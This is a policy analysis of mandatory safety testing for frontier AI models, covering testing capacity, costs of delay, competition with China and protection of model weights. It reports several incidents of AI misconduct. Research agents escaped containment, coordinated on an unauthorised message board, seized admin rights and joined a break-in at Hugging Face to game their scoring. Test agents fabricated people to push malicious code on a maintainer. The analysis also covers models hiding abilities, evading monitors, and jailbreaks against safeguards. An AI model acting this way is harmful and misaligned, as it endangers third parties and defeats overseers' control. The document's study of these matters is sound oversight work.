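Nobody knows the real rates, because testers don't have a large set of models they know are dangerous. They can measure part of the miss rate by telling a model to hide an ability and checking whether the tests reveal it, much as OpenAI did with Astra. This wouldn't show how often models hide abilities without being told to.

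### The July incidents

All these calculations assume that the danger begins at release. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it never intended to release. Agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to reach the internet and to leave one another messages through a shared internal service. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance.

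One of those models, comparable in scale to Sol, drove the break-in at Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests that month. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. They didn't examine the earlier events in training, and they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the logs.

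OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. The company had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

A release test wouldn't have applied to this model, and a test of its public relative, Sol, didn't uncover the problem. In its 26 June report on Sol, METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected misbehaviour inside the company and shared it. According to OpenAI's later timeline, an agent had first reached the internet without permission a month earlier, and agents gained administrator rights over the shared service on the day the report appeared. METR may have been right about Sol, but it could judge only what OpenAI had noticed and passed on. It also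 wrote that a traditional test before release can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading their monitors, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

Outside testers also had an accident that month. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

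UK AISI admitted that its own choices contributed. It had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, some tasks had faulty instructions, and nobody was watching the runs live. Its security staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Anthropic found four incidents in tests from one outside partner, which had wrongly told Claude it had no internet access. A testing mandate would lead to more tests like these, often on models without safeguards, so it would also need rules on how testers contain the models.

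### Testing before and after release

These incidents support the argument that much of the risk comes from internal deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. The institute still considers testing before release necessary, but would put more weight on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

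Release is still the right time to test for some dangers, because many more people can try to misuse a model once it is public. A jailbreak matters little while only the company's staff can use the model. But loss of control doesn't depend on release, and the July incidents happened without any malicious user.

OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and then went through a period of restricted use. For any model at least as capable as Sol, the company now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them. The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's November principles would require some checks before internal use, and the Massachusetts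 evaluations would include unreleased models.

More checks would catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. Suppose the 80% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate apply separately to tests before internal use, before release and before a major new tool. A dangerous model would then pass all three tests less than 1% of the time, while a safe one would have a 27% chance of at least one false alarm. These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. A model that hides an ability would probably hide it every time, so three tests would be little better than one. Monitoring the model's real work avoids part of this problem, because there is no test to recognise. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

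## Whether there are enough qualified testers

Testing a model before internal use, before release and before each major new tool would take about three times as much work as testing it once. Few organisations can do that work, and the American government's testing office is one of the smaller ones.

CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year in November, after the loan period had ended. The centre had recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most proposals use the old one. It has lost staff and has no permanent director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four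 days after he took over. His successor resigned within months.

UK AISI reports annual funding of £66 million (about $89 million) and more than 100 technical staff. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Britain's October budget added £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, that would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%.

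The capacity of private evaluators is harder to measure. METR relies mainly on donations, including about $17 million announced in 2024. Developers often use the same few organisations, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen METR as an embedded evaluator.

From its first agreements in August 2024 to May 2026, CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, after about two years. These totals include both quick and thorough tests. CAISI also tests Chinese models that nobody submits for approval, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which appear on NIST's list of its 2026 work.

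### How long the queue would be

CSIS counted the models that existed in May 2026 and found three above 10^26 operations and around fifteen more above 10^25. The number of releases would matter more to a testing office, because a developer can turn one training run into several products. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, a pace of about 30 a year. Five developers that each released a model every two months would also reach 30 a year.

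The average number of evaluations under way at once equals releases a year multiplied by the length of each test in years. With thirty releases a year and four-week tests, that is 30 × 4/52, or about 2.3. The table shows what happens if the number of releases or the test length doubles, and how many models an office with three teams would leave untested after a year.

| Releases a year | Weeks per test | Tests under way on average | Fewest teams that can keep up | Backlog after a year with three teams |
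|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 2.3 | 3 | No lasting backlog |
| 60 | 4 | 4.6 | 5 | 21 |
| 30 | 8 | 4.6 | 5 | About 10 |
| 60 | 8 | 9.2 | 10 | About 40 |

An office with just enough staff to test every model will still make some developers wait, because releases don't arrive evenly. If 30 releases a year arrived at random and every test took exactly four weeks, a model would wait nearly two weeks on average for one of three teams. A fourth team would cut the average wait to two or three days. To keep waits short, the office therefore needs some staff who are idle in quiet months, which is hard to defend in a budget hearing.

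CAISI's past rate of about 24 evaluations a year looks close to the 30 in the first row. But four weeks may be too short for a thorough test. UK AISI worked on the biological safeguards of OpenAI's models for about three months in 2025. Testing 30 models at three stages would require 90 evaluations a year, with about seven under way at any time.

### What a larger CAISI would cost

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of the jobs that the White House's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary had given CAISI. It estimated how many staff each job needed after talking to people at evaluation organisations and comparing staffing at peers such as UK AISI. It assumed that each employee would cost about $350,000 a year, which is the top salary on the ordinary federal scale in Washington, $195,200, multiplied by about 1.8 to cover other costs.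 IFP then added 10% for overhead, and on top of that total another 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing.

A centre that could do every job on the list would cost $84 million a year, and one that ran only basic evaluations and dropped many of the secondary jobs would cost $26 million. Based on IFP's percentages, $84 million would pay for about 185 people and a little under $6 million of computing.

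IFP's estimate probably understates the cost of compulsory testing because it covers CAISI's existing assignments, which include no legal deadlines. It also assumes that a finished test can run for many years before it needs major updates, which seems optimistic after two of OpenAI's tools beat UK AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours.

The computing budget looks small too. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Thirty evaluations at that price would cost $12 million, twice IFP's figure. Testing a release differs from investigating an incident, and developers may supply the computing free, as OpenAI did here. But UK AISI has warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that the most informative tests "may be expensive", according to MLex's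 *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged CAISI would need $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up with high-security computing facilities. The $100 million a year that Sexton wants falls within the annual range. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has asked for the same amount.

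Congress has been considering much less. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, in a budget prepared before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). According to Transformer, some members wanted to authorise closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule limited the bill to the $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

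More money wouldn't give CAISI more influence. Transformer reported that CAISI had only a peripheral role in the decisions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. The system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, since CAISI may report its findings privately, but it leaves Congress with little basis for deciding whether to increase the agency's funding.

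### What happens when the testers are late

A law that requires testing also has to say what happens if the testers don't finish on time. The proposals differ widely.

| Proposal | If testers fall behind |
|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | The company can launch, because the review is voluntary |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The company can launch without penalty once the deadline passes |
| EU Code of Practice | The company can skip the outside test if an early search finds no suitable evaluator |
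| Anthropic's June framework | The company can launch between reviews, but a missing or rushed evaluation gives an agency grounds to act |
| Khan's alternative | The testers get a time-limited extension |
| Sexton's criteria and the AI Threat Prevention Act | The company waits |

Suppose a testing office has two teams, each test takes one team four weeks, and companies release 60 models a year. The office can test 26 of them. If companies can launch anyway, 34 models reach the public without a finished test, and a nominally mandatory law covers fewer than half of all releases. If companies have to wait, those 34 models are still in the queue at the end of the year, and a newly submitted model faces a delay of about 16 months. A six-week extension would let the two teams finish only three more tests. Extensions help when several launches coincide, but not much when the office is permanently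 too small.

The default for late tests also affects who wants CAISI to succeed. If late tests don't delay a launch, developers lose nothing when CAISI is short of staff, and Congress can weaken the requirement by cutting CAISI's budget without changing the law. If late tests do delay launches, the same cut would hold up developers' products, so they would have a strong reason to lobby for more testers. Drug regulation works this way. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewers, and in return the agency commits to target review times. If it misses a target, the drug still can't go on sale. Five AI developers could fund IFP's $84 million centre for about $17 million each, although it would then depend on money from the companies it tests.

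Making companies wait is safer when the testing office has enough staff, but it is hard to justify when the office doesn't, because the delay would then have nothing to do with a model's danger. A law could require a wait only for models that a short screening test flags, and let the rest launch on time.

### Finding and hiring testers

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) attributes the shortage of AI specialists to slow federal hiring, uncompetitive pay and the low prestige of government jobs. Its proposals include higher salaries for technical staff, more hiring outside the normal civil service rules, and a reserve of specialists who would work for the government while keeping their private careers. IFP also thinks senior researchers would need salaries above the ordinary federal maximum.

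Special hiring rules would speed up recruitment, but the people who best understand frontier models have mostly worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, who leads CAISI's safety work, once led model alignment at OpenAI. Transformer attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and no salary would protect a tester from such hostility. Reservists who kept their jobs at AI companies would be in an even harder position, because they might be testing a rival's unreleased model.

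### Accrediting private testers

California will certify private testers but does not yet require anyone to use them before a release. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed S.B. 813, which sets standards for independent verification organisations, and another law that creates a registry of evaluators, according to a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost. The state must certify organisations under S.B. 813 by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit requirement takes effect. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend whether evaluators should have to work inside the companies and what an adequate audit would involve.

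Part of the profession is trying to write its own standards. AVERI, an organisation that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The founding paper, by Brundage and colleagues (2026), had contributors from organisations including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, a long-established product-testing company.

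Accreditation works best when there is an agreed test. NIST already accredits private laboratories to check encryption products against a published federal standard. But NIST still has to review the laboratories' reports, and in recent years vendors have often waited more than a year for approval. Certifying more private AI testers could therefore shift the delay to the government office that reviews their reports. There isn't yet a standard for testing loss of control that a laboratory could be accredited to apply.

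Accredited testers would still depend on their clients. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both laws, said evaluators had told her they "have to be careful" because they want companies to let them back in. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators would then depend less on clients, but one body would decide who could work in the field.

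Private firms already build tests for CAISI. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Rules on testers' independence should cover the people who write the tests as well as those who run them.

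### Letting AI do the testing

AI could add testing capacity faster than hiring could. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages, which one person would need about 29 working weeks to read at a minute each. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs and finished in six days, although they had planned for two.

The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them, since a version of it had taken part in the attack. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was using unproven tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time". TNW noted that OpenAI had supplied the tool and the funding and was the subject of the investigation.

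Testers could use another company's model and check its work by hand. If a person read 3,000 randomly chosen messages, which would take about 50 hours, and found nothing wrong, the true rate of bad messages would probably be below 0.1%. Up to 70 of the 70,000 messages could still be bad, and a single one might be enough to show that agents were planning an attack. AI can therefore do much of the reading and repetitive work, but people still have to decide what to look for.

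### Accepting other countries' results

If five countries each tested all 30 releases, they would run 150 evaluations a year. If they accepted one another's results, they could divide the 30 among themselves, or test fewer models more thoroughly. The American and British institutes jointly tested one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model in late 2024. Australia opened an AI security centre in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The EU has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

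The United States and the EU accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but each decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Accepting each other's AI tests would probably be harder, because the most sensitive tests for weapons risks use classified information. In September 2026 the White House asked British testers to wait their turn, which showed how quickly cooperation can stop. Some duplication is also useful, because one institute may catch a flaw that another misses.

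### Does the law have to wait for the profession?

Supporters of an early mandate argue that demand has to come first, because a firm won't train 50 testers for clients who may never arrive. Illinois gave auditors almost 18 months' notice, so firms can plan their hiring around a known date. The voluntary promises in the September accord may also bring in some work, but an AI company could stop paying for it at any time.

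Others think a law can't create expertise by a deadline. Khan says OpenAI's blueprint covers a multi-year effort in single sentences, and notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody had settled which incidents count. When Congress in 1933 required companies selling securities to have their accounts audited, it could rely on an existing profession, since New York had begun licensing public accountants in 1896. If AI testing became compulsory before anyone could tell good testers from bad, the first firms to win licences might be the ones that asked the fewest questions, and they would have an interest in keeping standards low.

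The objection that there are too few qualified testers is stronger for model tests than for compliance audits, which can draw on accountants and lawyers who already know how to check a company's records. It is a reason to start small but a poor reason to delay the requirement until CAISI is ready, as OpenAI proposes, because Congress could then postpone testing indefinitely by not funding it. A fixed starting date with a narrow scope avoids both problems. One team can test 13 models a year at four weeks each, so even at its present size CAISI could probably begin with the ten most capable releases. Congress could widen the requirement as it paid for more teams.

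## What a testing requirement would cost in time and competitiveness

Even an office with enough testers would need time to test each model, and opponents of a mandate think developers can't spare it. A company may sell its best model for only a few months before a better one replaces it, so a wait of several weeks uses up much of the period when the model earns the most. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July 2026 and replaced it as its strongest model with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A 30-day wait is more than half of those eight weeks. Customers who want the strongest model can switch to a rival, perhaps in a country with no such rule. During the wait, hospitals, programmers and security teams keep using a weaker tool.

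The comparison is slightly misleading, because a rule that covered every model would also delay the successor. Sol would still have had eight weeks as OpenAI's best model, starting and ending a month later. But customers would get each new model a month later than they could have. The company's own researchers could still use the newest model during that month, unless the rule also covered internal deployment.

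### How long outside testers get now

A waiting period delays a release only by the days it adds to the testing the developer would have done anyway. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the published durations of outside tests up to GPT-5.5. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The list leaves out every release for which nobody published a duration, so it may not be typical. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6.

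| Model and launch | Outside testers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with first access four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access seven days before launch |
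| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI and CAISI | 8 days and about a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Three working days and about a week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private organisations | More than a month, on safeguards |

The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most tests of serious risks. A law making that the minimum would have delayed the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 by about three weeks and those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 by little or nothing. The extra time would have been useful for Opus 4.6, which Apollo Research did not formally assess because developing the experiments would have taken too long.

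Limited access to models adds to the time pressure on testers. Testers told Axios that they sometimes had days instead of weeks, and that several groups often had to share one connection to the model with a cap on its use (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Developers could remove the cap so that testers could do more in the same number of days. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training, which would take much of the work out of the launch schedule. They would still have to check the final version. UK AISI, for example, never managed to confirm that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked.

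### Releases that waited in 2026

No American law delayed a frontier model in 2026, but several launches were late or limited. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. It released Fable 5, a model of similar strength, to the public on 9 June, once that model had stronger safeguards. The wait of about two months was mostly the company's own choice.

The government caused the next two delays. Its export control order of 12 June barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version for approved defenders with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a preview for about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6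 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released it to the public 13 days later, after more testing by CAISI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer officials' questions.

OpenAI also held back models itself. It paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before the September launch because the model triggered safety protocols, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). On 28 September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about security. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (NPR, 2026). OpenAI had to weigh the new version's greater persistence at tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

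These cases weaken the claim that any delay would be ruinous, because both companies accepted delays of weeks and remained among the leaders. But a delay required by law would hurt a company more than a voluntary one, which the company can end when a rival launches.

### What a month could cost a developer

In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10% from its first day on sale. A 30-day delay would then reduce revenue by at most about $0.6 billion, or about 3% of the quarter's total. The loss would be smaller if customers took time to adopt the model, and the lost profit would be smaller still because running the model costs money.

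The table varies the assumptions. "Overlap" means the developer would have spent 20 of the 30 days working on its safeguards anyway. In the rows where rivals also wait, half of the extra sales would have come from rivals' customers. The developer gets those sales a month late, but for that month it also keeps customers it would have lost to rivals' new models.

| Assumptions | Revenue forgone |
|---|---|
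| 30 days, no overlap, rivals don't wait | $0.57 billion |
| 30 days with 20 days of overlap | $0.19 billion |
| 30 days, rivals wait too | $0.28 billion |
| 30 days with overlap, rivals wait too | $0.09 billion |
| 90 days, no overlap, rivals don't wait | $1.7 billion |
| 30 days, no overlap, and customers worth 2% of revenue leave for a year | $1.9 billion |

The last row should worry developers most, because lost customers cost more than the delay itself. Customers would be most likely to leave if a competitor launched during the wait, which could happen even under a rule that applied to everyone. The cost would also recur with each launch. Under the first row's assumptions, a developer with four launches a year would forgo about $2.3 billion annually.

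### What compliance would cost

Estimates of compliance costs differ mainly in what they include. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that meeting the rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to check compliance. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, estimated that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels institute that had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that this figure applied the costs to too many systems, since only a minority of AI systems would count as high-risk.

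Both estimates concern products such as recruitment software, so they are a poor guide to frontier models. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute produced a more relevant estimate in 2025 by asking several AI models how much work a version of New York's RAISE Act would create. Their answers ranged from about 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or $0.3 million to $0.8 million at an assumed $300 an hour. AI models' guesses are weak evidence, and the final law is milder than the version they assessed. But even if the cost were ten times higher, it would be small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

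Testing a model can cost millions of dollars, but for the largest companies, delaying a release would cost far more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of a popular hacking test would need unpublished software flaws, which could cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Forty of them would cost $2 million to $4 million, and the testers would have to keep replacing them as companies fixed the flaws. If five developers funded a full-size CAISI, each would pay $17 million a year, which Anthropic earned in a little over two hours in the third quarter of 2026.

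### Would a wait hand the lead to China?

How much an American delay would help foreign rivals depends on the size of the American lead. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese advances were putting more pressure on American companies. But by late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. These figures are all rough, and the first is DeepSeek's estimate of its own model.

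A 30-day wait would use up a third of a three-month lead and a ninth of a nine-month lead. A 90-day wait would use up nearly all of the shorter lead and a third of the longer one. So an American model released 30 days late would still be ahead of its Chinese rivals on any of these estimates, but one released 90 days late might not be. If every American model came out 30 days late, the lead in released models would shrink by 30 days in total, not by 30 days for each model.

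Testing before release need not shrink the lead inside the laboratories, because developers could keep using their newest models for research, and the government could use them before the public did. The argument about competition with China is much stronger against rules on internal use. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply again to each much stronger model. Three waits of 60 days could add up to six months of delay, as long as the entire lead by DeepSeek's higher estimate.

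A later release might also slow Chinese developers, because they can't train their models on an American model's answers until they have access to it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said in April that the United States had evidence of Chinese developers doing this in "industrial-scale distillation campaigns".

China's filing process can take months, but it doesn't seem to have been the main thing slowing Chinese developers. DeepSeek attributed its limited V4 Pro service to a shortage of advanced computing capacity. This is weak evidence, since a Chinese company would be unlikely to blame its regulator in public. Chinese companies can also sell abroad while a domestic filing is pending, because the rules cover only services offered to the public in China.

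Some supporters of testing reject the idea of a race. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate hearing in April that American AI must stay ahead of China's, but not at the cost of losing control of it. That is a reason to accept a smaller lead, but it doesn't show how much smaller.

### What defenders and patients would lose

Delay also harms people who would have used the model well. The June shutdown is the clearest example. Approved organisations were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their software until they lost access on 12 June. Some American organisations got it back on 26 June, but foreign partners waited longer.

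The shutdown probably took little away from attackers. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all the older and weaker models the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to those models could check it. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

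When a new model is delayed, patients lose the improvement it would have made over the model their doctors already use. If the older model helps a hospital catch 90 errors a month and the new one would help it catch 95, a month's delay means five more missed errors. Across thousands of hospitals that is still a serious loss, and it is easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients the new model would have helped. Drug regulation has the same problem. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law on drug approval had harmed patients more by keeping useful medicines from them than it had helped them by keeping out useless ones. Other economists dispute his estimate, but few deny that the delays did some harm.

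### Staged release and other ways to shorten the wait

Supporters of a mandate say most of these costs come from poorly designed requirements. In a staged release, the developer first gives the model to a limited group, such as security teams or hospitals, while testing continues. Defenders lose little from the delay, and the developer earns some of its new revenue at once. If approved customers would account for 40% of the new model's extra sales, the developer in the illustration above would forgo about $0.34 billion during a 30-day wait instead of $0.57 billion.

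A developer can also release a model's abilities in stages, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI similarly reserved GPT-5.5's riskier hacking abilities for vetted users. The public can then use a new model for ordinary work while testers concentrate on the abilities that could do harm. This works only if the safeguards hold, and UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's in six hours.

If a release is staged, someone has to choose the first customers. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that Sam Altman told his staff the government would be approving access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer". OpenAI complied but said it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). A company denied early access may fall behind a competitor that has it. Foreign central banks and intelligence agencies complained of a similar disadvantage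 when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview almost entirely to American organisations. A law could reduce the problem by opening early access to anyone who meets set criteria.

Fixed deadlines would make the wait predictable for developers. A company that knows it must allow 30 days can submit a late version of the model while it finishes its safeguards and launch plans. It can't plan for an order like the one in June, which arrived three days after launch. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, would replace such orders with a review agency set up by law and remedies in proportion to the fault. Proportionate remedies need some agreement on how serious a fault is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker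 can use it, and how easily someone can find it. The flaw that Amazon reported would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right.

A law could also require tests only for large jumps in ability. Anthropic has promised the government expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas that matter for national security, a threshold that would exempt most updates. GPT-6 Astra would clearly meet it, since it is the first model OpenAI has rated at its highest level of hacking risk, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). But a rule based on hacking skill might have exempted GPT-5.6 Sol, which outside testers rated equal to or only slightly above its predecessor, and some Sol agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Such a rule would need to count changes in behaviour as well as in skill, and to require a short screening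 test for every major release.

### The cost of an accident

Developers would also lose money if they released a dangerous model. After two 737 MAX crashes, American regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months, and Boeing put the cost at around $20 billion. If an AI accident cost a developer the same, a wait that costs $0.57 billion would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of such an accident by nearly three percentage points per launch. With 20 days of overlap, the required reduction falls to about one point. That is a lot to expect of tests that can miss a hidden ability, so a company considering only its own finances would probably choose a short wait or none.

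If harm to other people is counted, a wait costing the same $0.57 billion would be justified if it prevented a $1 trillion disaster only about once in 1,750 launches. One company's accident would also hurt other developers. The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after its order against Anthropic, although Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been discussing the launch with officials before that order. After a real disaster, Congress might stop every frontier launch for months, including those of companies that had tested carefully.

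## Protecting model weights and trade secrets during outside testing

Outside testing can cause harm if it helps someone steal the model. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights could keep a working copy permanently and remove its safeguards. Any outside test gives more people access to the model, but tests vary widely in how much access they require.

### What a tester might need

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access by depth. With black-box access, a tester can only ask questions and read what comes back. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access removes the limits. In practice a tester might ask for any of these, from shallowest to deepest:

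| Access | What the tester can learn | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Questions through an interface | Which dangerous requests get past the safeguards | The tricks that worked |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do if every safeguard failed | The login, which would give a criminal a model that doesn't refuse |
| The model's reasoning text | Whether a poor score reflects a refusal or a real lack of ability | Text that a rival could use to train its own model |
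| Fine-tuning, or further training on the tester's examples | Whether a little extra training brings out a hidden ability | A recipe for removing the safeguards |
| The weights and internal records | How the model works inside, and whether the company has described its own tests accurately | The model itself, the training methods and the settings of the filters |

Small additions to a tester's access can reveal more than a developer expects. Some interfaces report the probability of each possible next word. The model's last layer produces these scores by multiplying a list of *d* internal numbers by a large table, so the scores can vary in only about *d* independent ways, even with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. A tester who collects slightly more than *d* sets of scores can therefore calculate *d*, a measure of the model's size that companies usually keep secret. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini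 and colleagues used this method to recover the last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20.

Testers miss things when they can only question a model and read its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare this to doing biology without a microscope. Testers who can also see the model's internal signals can search for hidden backdoors and for dangerous abilities that the model doesn't show in its answers.

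Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access for models whose release depends on the result. This is awkward for supporters of a veto, because tests with greater consequences for a company require deeper access, which exposes more to theft.

### Has a tester ever caused a leak?

Opponents of compulsory testing argue that each outside group gives foreign governments another way to steal model weights and trade secrets. If five groups test a developer's models and each has a 1% chance a year of a serious breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 5% a year. Groups that test for several developers are more attractive targets, because one break-in could expose the secrets of all of them.

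There is no public record of an outside evaluator leaking a frontier model's weights, but a company might not announce such a leak, and most evaluators struggle to get copies of the weights, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). Weights have leaked after developers gave them to other outsiders. In 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. Mistral said in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

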